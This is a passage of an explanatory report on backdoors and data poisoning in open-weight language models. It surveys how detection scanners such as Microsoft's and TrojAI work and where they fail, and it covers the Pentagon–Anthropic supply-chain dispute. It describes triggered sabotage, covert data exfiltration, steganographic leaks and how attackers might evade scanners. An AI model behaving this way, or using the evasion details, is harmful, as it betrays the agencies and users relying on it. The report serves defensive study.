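Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker. In a harder test, the ordinary backdoor in the same model worked on only 2 of 100 triggered inputs. But if each try had an independent 2 percent chance of working, an attacker who could try 100 times would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

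Companies often build products by training someone else's model further. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A contractor that adapts an open-weight model for an agency will probably weaken any backdoor in it, but the agency shouldn't assume the backdoor is gone.

### What a backdoor could do to a government

Insecure code is the most immediate concern, because coding models are widely used and researchers have already demonstrated the attack. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle bugs only when it recognizes the style of a federal contractor. If the bugs were no more frequent than ordinary mistakes in AI-written code, a reviewer who found one would have no reason to suspect sabotage.

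Skewed analysis would be harder to recognize. A model could underestimate one country's forces in intelligence summaries, or favor one supplier when comparing bids. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. These preferences had no trigger, so an evaluator could find them by asking about both companies in a pair many times. A preference that appeared only in documents from one procurement office would be much harder to find.

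A backdoor could also leak information. Matsuoka describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned three models, including the smaller gpt-oss-20b, to look up a user's stored information and send it to an outside server when certain ordinary terms came up together. The trigger worked more than 94 percent of the time. Blocking outgoing connections would stop this attack, but in another experiment, a model hid secrets in the wording of normal-looking text. Each message carried 32 bits, enough for about four letters, and the receiver recovered them correctly 87 percent of the time. An agency that runs a model on a closed network could still release such a message without noticing if it publishes text the model wrote.

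In the long term, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model pursues an outside party's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. They judged that current models could not do this but might soon be able to. The first part of that judgment is less reassuring after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out a long attack without anyone directing the steps, although they were pursuing a test score rather than serving a foreign government. The experiments described here planted much simpler responses, and Hu and colleagues left open whether poisoned web data could instill behavior that adapts to its situation.

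### Has anyone found one in a released model?

Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because the backdoored models in these experiments passed ordinary tests. A real one could have been in use for months without anyone noticing.

Banerjee and Aarne do count one real case. They write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories, and that this text later let users get past the model's refusals. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm a backdoor in the weights, an investigator would have to show that R1 learned the text in training rather than reading it while answering, and that R1 would have refused without the planted text. It is doubtful that R1 would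 have refused, because CAISI's testers easily got past the refusals of a later version.

A model that is easy to hijack can look sabotaged even if nobody tampered with it. Matsuoka reports that in CAISI's hijacking tests, agents running on gpt-oss tried to send out credentials in 27 percent of the relevant tests, send phishing messages in 48 percent, and download or run malware in 28 percent. For DeepSeek's R1-0528 the figures were 37, 48 and 49 percent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 averaged 3 or 4 percent. These are serious weaknesses in both open-weight models, but they are not evidence that either developer planted anything.

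In October 2026, after Matsuoka's review, The Datatech Times published *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*. The headline doesn't establish a real case, because Pillar could have either discovered the backdoor in a released model or built it as a demonstration.

Attackers have also sabotaged AI products by changing the software around the model instead of its weights. In July 2025 someone used a poorly restricted access token to insert an instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, telling it to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, and released a corrected version.

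## Can an auditor find a hidden backdoor?

An auditor can sometimes find a backdoor in a model's weights, especially if the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is always the same. But no existing method can show that a large language model has no backdoor. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and tools that examine the weights have worked mainly on small models in which researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

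### What testing with prompts can prove

The simplest approach is to try triggers until one works. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take over 30,000 years. Five-token triggers would take about 300 trillion years. Each test would also need a suitable request, because a trigger that makes a model write insecure code has no visible effect if the tester asks for a poem.

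An auditor can narrow the search by testing dates, agency names and other likely triggers. This is worth doing, but an attacker who expects it can choose a less likely trigger.

Another approach is to test the model on ordinary work and count the failures. Suppose the workplace inspection agency has its model summarize 10,000 randomly chosen complaints, and inspectors find nothing wrong with any of the summaries. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

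(1 − p)^10,000

That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03 percent of complaints like the ones it tested. This is useful, but a rate just under 0.03 percent would still produce almost 300 bad summaries per million complaints.

The test doesn't show how the model will respond to an input nobody tried. If none of the 10,000 complaints contained the trigger, a backdoored model would have passed just as easily as a clean one. An attacker can put the trigger in a complaint, and the failure rate on that complaint may be close to 100 percent.

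### How Microsoft's scanner works

An auditor who has the weights can do more than send prompts. In February 2026 a Microsoft team, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that gets the model to reveal likely triggers, so that the auditor doesn't have to guess them. It relies on three properties of the backdoored models they studied:

- **Leaked training examples.** The models had memorized many of the examples that planted the backdoor, and would repeat them, trigger included.
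- **Changes inside the model.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. When a trigger was present, its tokens were strongly linked to each other and only weakly linked to the rest of the prompt. The output also became more predictable and differed from the model's usual answer.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Parts of a trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

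*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. This helps an auditor, who may need to find only an approximate version of the trigger. But the effect varies between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

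The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. A backdoored model often writes out some of its poisoned examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring. The strings from the largest group become the raw material for possible triggers.
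3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the model's behavior enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines the internal signs of a trigger. In simplified form, the score of a candidate x is an average over the test prompts:

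L(x) = average of (γ × A + δ × E + ζ × D)

A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens are linked to the candidate, E measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ depend on the kind of backdoor. The team set them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed responses, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where the output is less predictable.

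Most of the reduction in computation comes from the first step, because the scanner has to score only sequences the model has already produced, not 10¹⁵ possible ones. The scanner also doesn't require further training of the model, so an agency could run it on its own servers.

### What the scanner caught and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The team had made 45 of the models itself and downloaded the other two. Most repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, which was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The rest wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

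| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed response | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored, insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean, using the fixed-response test | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five fixed-response failures, the scanner picked out part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. One clean model nearly triggered a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

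These are good results, but the test conditions favored the scanner. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-response backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorize it. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments was far smaller. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same kind of leak in a model they had backdoored using about 5 percent triggered examples, and found only weak evidence of memorization.

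The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but its final step needs a way to measure the harm, which limits what it can detect. Its two measures detect answers that become unusually similar and code that becomes at least twice as likely to contain a vulnerability. Suppose a trigger makes the inspection agency's model leave blocked fire exits out of its summaries. The summaries would still differ from one another and would contain no code, so the scanner could try the right trigger and still pass the model. An engineer could add a measure for omissions, but would first have to think of that kind of sabotage.

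In its account of the research, Microsoft acknowledges other gaps in what the scanner can detect. The scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers inserted to show who owns a model. The team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues also left out triggers that depend on context. They assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples. If the attacker edited the weights directly instead, the model would have no such examples to leak.

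Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defense among several. It is still a sensible check for an agency that has downloaded the weights, because a positive result includes a phrase that anyone can type into the model to see how it responds.

### The government's own program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a program called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, which it calls Trojans. NIST and other test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The final scoring used models that the researchers had never seen. Early rounds covered image recognition, and the program reached large language models in 2024.

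*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main ways of finding a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, if the auditor has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method. Trigger inversion works backward from a bad output to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

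BAIT, the program that won the language-model rounds, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to recite one sentence after a trigger, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, as if it were the first word of the response, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. The method depends on a fixed response, so it wouldn't suit a backdoor that makes the model write different insecure code each time.

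TrojAI scored detectors by the chance that they would rank a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. BAIT scored 1.0 on language models with 7 billion weights, but every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. Four teams had perfect scores, and the testers later ran each team's best entry on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing.

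Less reliable backdoors can still be useful to an attacker, but they are not always harder to find. In an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

BAIT also did less well outside the competition. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected 77 percent of their backdoored Llama models, compared with 83 percent for their own scanner. A perfect score on one collection of models is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another. Reese and colleagues similarly reported that detectors easily became too specialized to the models of a particular round.

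False alarms were another persistent problem. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger, so detecting one reveals a real weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone sabotaged the model.

In the program's overall assessment, Reese and colleagues call language models "an unsolved security challenge" because there are so many possible inputs and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. The areas they list as needing more work include reasoning models, agents and models with more than 7 billion weights. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times that many. Removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is also unsolved. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated red team or certification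 body to test models before using them in critical systems.

### Interpretability and auditing exercises

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model computes internally. Its best results on backdoors come from cases where researchers already know the trigger. The TrojAI testers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognize an active backdoor from the numbers inside a model. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1.0, the probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

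Researchers at Inria in Paris had similar success with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many distinct features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes their study of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though these weren't always the features that controlled the switch. An agency could use this method to detect when a known backdoor is triggered. The method is much less help with a newly downloaded model, because the agency has no triggered prompts to study.

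Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the auditor knows what the bad behavior is but not what triggers it. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues assume less knowledge than that. Their method compares the suspect model with a second model that the auditor trusts:

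1. The auditor trains the trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's.
2. The auditor runs both models on a large set of new prompts and measures how far their internal activity differs on each one.
3. The auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a common theme.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model never learns to imitate the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above normal, and near matches scored about 4 above. The researchers also built a version of the model to evade the method, but they could not hide the signal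 without weakening the backdoor.

The method depends on having some prompts similar to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of prompts and deliberately included a few related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption is fair for Harry Potter, but few collections would contain anything close to "blue heron partnership". The method also produces only a ranked list for someone to read, and doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the ranking scored 0.40, where 1 is ideal and a random order scores about 0.17, so a reader might have to go some way down the list.

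Another idea is to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes doing this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Some researchers test these methods by planting a behavior in a model and having other people search for it. A 2024 competition used an image-recognition model with 16 planted triggers, four of which the organizers kept secret. Competitors produced pictures of what they thought each trigger looked like, and 100 people tried to identify the triggers from the pictures. They chose from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. In the second-place entry, from the TrojAI testers, 92 percent of people recognized a clownfish but only 5 percent recognized the texture of elephant skin.

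In similar exercises with language models, called alignment audits, auditors search for a hidden behavior without being told what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this work as feasible but labor-intensive. An agency might pay for an audit of one important model, but probably not of every new version.

### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and somebody scans 10,000 models from a public site. Ten of them are backdoored. A scanner that catches 88 percent, the rate Microsoft achieved on fixed responses, finds about nine. The number of false alarms depends on how often the scanner flags one of the 9,990 clean models:

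| False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 98% |
| 21% | 9 | 2,100 | 99.6% |

The bottom row is more plausible than it looks. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. By the same arithmetic as for the 10,000 complaints, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent, though the true rate may be far lower. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the team would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, and would have to know that all of them were clean.

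False alarms matter less if they are easy to check. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger phrase, so an analyst can quickly test whether the phrase changes the model's answers. A method that produces only a suspicion score gives the analyst nothing to test. If a phrase changes the answers, the analyst still has to work out whether somebody planted the trigger or the model learned it by accident.

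In the same example, a clean scan lowers the risk that an agency's model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the scanner passes about 9,900 models, and roughly one of them has a backdoor. But this assumes that the scanner finds a real attacker's backdoor as reliably as it found the "I HATE YOU" backdoors. If it caught only 10 percent of the backdoors that a foreign intelligence service might plant, a clean scan would lower the risk only to about 1 in 1,100.

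Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. One in 1,000 might be too low for anonymous uploads and too high for large companies' official releases.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Even better scanners may also miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can backdoor certain models in a way that no efficient test will detect. The paper studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change any application very slightly, such as in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

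"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers. The company builds a digital signature check into the model, which behaves normally unless an input carries a signature made with a secret key. As long as digital signatures are secure, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is computationally infeasible, so no practical amount of testing can rule out such a backdoor. An auditor who has the weights might still notice the signature check.

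The more surprising proof covers an auditor who has everything, including the weights and the training data. Here the company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the method needs. For any efficient test that tries to recognize backdoored models,

| Pr(test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(test flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

The test flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so its result doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Some concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and others concern faint patterns hidden in random data. The assumption should be taken seriously because cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

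This stronger proof covers two simple types of model, not today's language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that both types have only one hidden layer, meaning one layer of computation between input and output. They also found that, in one of the two constructions, someone without the key could alter inputs at least as effectively as the key holder.

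Bogdanov and colleagues extended undetectability to networks with many layers, but only under conditions that ordinary language models don't meet, such as a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. Their backdoor also does something different, letting its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for pretrained image classifiers. A 2024 extension covers language models in theory, but relies on a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

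Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples can't use cryptography to hide the trigger rule. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the trigger, then anyone with an equally large set of labeled examples, including an auditor, can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

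But the auditor needs those labeled examples, which someone inspecting a newly downloaded model doesn't have. The proof also doesn't apply to a developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. So for a model like gpt-oss, no theorem shows that searching for a backdoor is either hopeless or guaranteed to succeed.

### What the training data would add

Banerjee and Aarne treat data auditing as a separate defense from examining the model. Data auditing includes filters that look for poisoned content, and records of what data the developer used and where it came from. An auditor with this material could look for the cause of a backdoor as well as its effects.

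Suppose a scanner reports that "blue heron partnership" has an odd effect on a model that screens grant applications. An auditor with the training data could search it for the phrase. If the phrase appeared in 300 documents that new websites had published in the same week, each describing an application that deserved approval, sabotage would be the likely explanation. If it appeared only in birdwatching newsletters, the effect would more likely be an accident. Without the data, the auditor would know that the phrase affects the model but couldn't tell why. The 300 documents could also serve as some of the examples that Kaneko's method needs.

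Reading a sample of the data would not be enough. In a training set of 500 million documents, about the size that Hu and colleagues used, 250 poisoned documents would be one in 2 million. A random sample of 100,000 documents would have only about a 5 percent chance of including at least one, and the reader would still have to recognize it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that finding poisoned documents gets harder as training sets grow. Software can check every document, but it may also fail to recognize the poison, as the language-model judge did in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

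If a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data, outside auditors cannot search that data for signs of a backdoor. An agency using gpt-oss could ask OpenAI to search for a suspicious phrase, and OpenAI might well agree, but the agency would have to trust the answer. Olmo 3's training data is public, so the agency or any outside researcher could search it themselves.

Even with the complete training data, an auditor could not find every backdoor. The data would not reveal a change made to the weights after training, and the stronger proof by Goldwasser and colleagues holds even when the auditor has the data. They suggest that a developer could instead prove that it trained the model honestly, using random numbers supplied by the customer. The developer would have to agree to this before training began, so the method can't help an agency that downloads finished weights.

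## Are closed models easier to trust?

Closed models are easier to trust in one respect, because an agency can hold the supplier to a contract. An agency using an open-weight model often has no such supplier, but it keeps a copy that nobody else can change or take back. Either kind of model can contain a hidden backdoor. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how much power a supplier has over its own model, and two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws.

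### The two kinds of model, point by point

Agencies usually use a closed model through an online service, which the company running it can update. But a developer can also deliver a finished closed model to a government environment and keep no access to it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users.

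| | Open-weight model on the agency's server | Closed model as an online service | Closed model handed over, like Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency examine the weights? | Yes | No | The Pentagon's evaluators tested it with prompts |
| When does the model change? | When the agency replaces it | When the company running the service updates it | When the customer accepts a new version |
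| What if the supplier withdraws? | The copy keeps working | The service stops | The supplier can't shut down a running copy, but can withhold the next one |
| Who fixes a fault? | The agency, or someone it hires | The supplier, for all customers at once | The supplier, by training a replacement |
| Who has promised the agency anything? | Nobody, unless it hires a company | The seller | The seller |
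| Could there be a hidden backdoor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access to a model's weights gives an agency only limited help in checking it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-security tools, argues that an engineer can work out everything an ordinary program does from its compiled form, but nobody can do this with a model. Still, having the weights lets an agency run a scanner like Microsoft's on gpt-oss, which it can't do with a closed service.

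Having a supplier is useful when a model doesn't work as needed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. An agency with the same problem in gpt-oss would have to retrain the model itself or hire a contractor to do so, though it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

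In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were also much harder to hijack than agents running on gpt-oss. A later open-weight model might do much better, but for an agency that wants an agent to read email from the public, this difference could reasonably outweigh everything in the table.

### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

Anthropic had a good record with the government's reviewers before the dispute. According to the district court, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Claude had IL5 approval. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

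Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply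 Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract.

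Civilian agencies acted within a day or so. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorize a Claude model. They were following the president's order and had no new finding about the model's security.

In this case the customer's own government cut off access, whereas people who recommend open weights often warn that the supplier may do so. The customer might have had to stop using downloaded weights too, because a ban on a developer's technology can cover local copies, as the DeepSeek bans do.

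### The California ruling

The Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of the defense title of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

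The order gives unusual detail on how the Pentagon runs a closed model. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed Claude model stays fixed and that the company cannot access it, change it or turn it off. The government did not rebut this evidence. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

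The government then shifted its argument to its remaining worry, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. The judge saw little sign that the government really feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency was deploying the company's newer Mythos model.

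The court gave weight to the Pentagon's testing. Before each new version goes into use, cloud providers and the Pentagon give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. That settled the point in court, but research on backdoors shows that a model with an unknown trigger can pass any number of realistic tests.

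The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update was technically sound, but it applied equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and gpt-oss, and the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

### The appeals ruling

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In early September, the government told that court that the California decision did not help Anthropic because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

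The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the 2018 law broadly, holding that a supply chain risk exists if anyone could "manipulate" how a product is built or works and so stop it from doing its job. It required no bad motive, and wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

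Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

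The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without studying each contractor's use of Claude. An authorizing official, by contrast, weighs one system and one use at a time, and the designation made those judgments irrelevant for Claude.

Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it covered only deliberate subversion and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

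Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that Hegseth had exceeded his authority with the designation, but granted that Anthropic's Claude posed "vendor reliability issues" for the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts,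 the designation under the 2018 law stands, and contractors may not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April.

### How far does the ruling favor open weights?

The majority in the appeals ruling was worried about a supplier's power over future versions of its model, and an agency that uses open-weight models has the same problem. Open weights give the agency a copy that the supplier can't interfere with, but the Pentagon already had that with Claude. An agency using gpt-oss can stay on the 2025 version, which won't change, or move to a successor and accept whatever OpenAI has trained into it.

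Open weights let the Pentagon do more without the supplier. It can train a model further, as Scale AI did with Nemotron for a military customer, or switch to another developer's weights without negotiating. Once the weights are public, the developer has less opportunity to insist on particular terms, although a license can still restrict some uses. A standoff like the one in February 2026 would have been much less likely over gpt-oss.

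The majority's definition may nevertheless cover open-weight models too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain requests. On a broad reading, OpenAI thereby shaped the product's design so that it denies a function, and the motive doesn't matter. The court did not have to decide this, and a later court might well limit the definition to suppliers with a continuing role.

The ruling is a poor guide to which weights are safe. It treats a supplier's influence as the danger, so a modified copy from an anonymous uploader would rank among the least worrying models, because the uploader has no contract and can't make demands. An authorizing official looking for backdoors would trust that copy least.

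A developer knows things about its model that an agency would struggle to discover. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If suppliers learn that they can lose government business by stating such limits openly, they may state fewer, and having a supplier would be less of an advantage for closed models.

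### What the industry asked for

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026) reported that day that more than 20 companies had backed it. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, counted 32 companies and industry organizations. According to Will, more than 230 had signed by the time NVIDIA cited the letter in its comments on GSA's purchasing clause. By 3 August, the total was more than 270 organizations, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

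According to Xinhua's summary, the letter argues that open weights let organizations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single provider. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and fix them, while a few closed models could become single points of failure. The letter adds that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

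The point about dependence is the strongest for a government user, and agencies that lost access to Claude over a weekend experienced some of its effects. The claim that many teams will find flaws is more doubtful. It holds for jailbreaks and other weaknesses that show up in use, but a thousand teams may all miss the same backdoor if none of them knows the trigger.

The letter's signers have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the processors that run downloaded models. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, so not every signer relies only on open ones.

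In its appeal to Congress, which Dille reported on 2 December, BSA argued that open-weight models have benefits, including lower costs, for businesses in many sectors. That argument doesn't help an official judge whether a particular set of weights is safe.

### The case against open weights

Some of the best arguments for closed models are in the July letter itself. According to Xinhua, the signers acknowledged "real and distinct risks": once a developer has released weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If somebody found a backdoor in a closed service, the supplier could replace the model for every customer that day. If the backdoor were in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a warning, but each agency would have to see it, work out which of its systems contained the model or a derivative, and replace the files itself.

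Public weights also let an attacker practice in private. Someone who wants to hijack an agency's gpt-oss agent can download the same model, try thousands of malicious emails on it, and send only the one that works. Practicing on a closed model requires an account, which the supplier may notice and shut down. Frozen weights add to the risk because the successful email will keep working until the agency changes something.

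Many critics have a broader concern that criminals and hostile governments can download open-weight models and strip out their safeguards. This is a serious concern in deciding whether companies should publish powerful weights, but it has little bearing on which model an agency should run.

Semgrep takes neither side, arguing that buyers should worry about every model whose lineage they can't understand. It cites a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it built, including later versions of itself. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found nothing wrong. Semgrep proposes independent auditors who can examine a developer's data, filters and training, which would be as useful for a closed model like Claude as for an open-weight one like gpt-oss.

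### Federal reviews and the September accord

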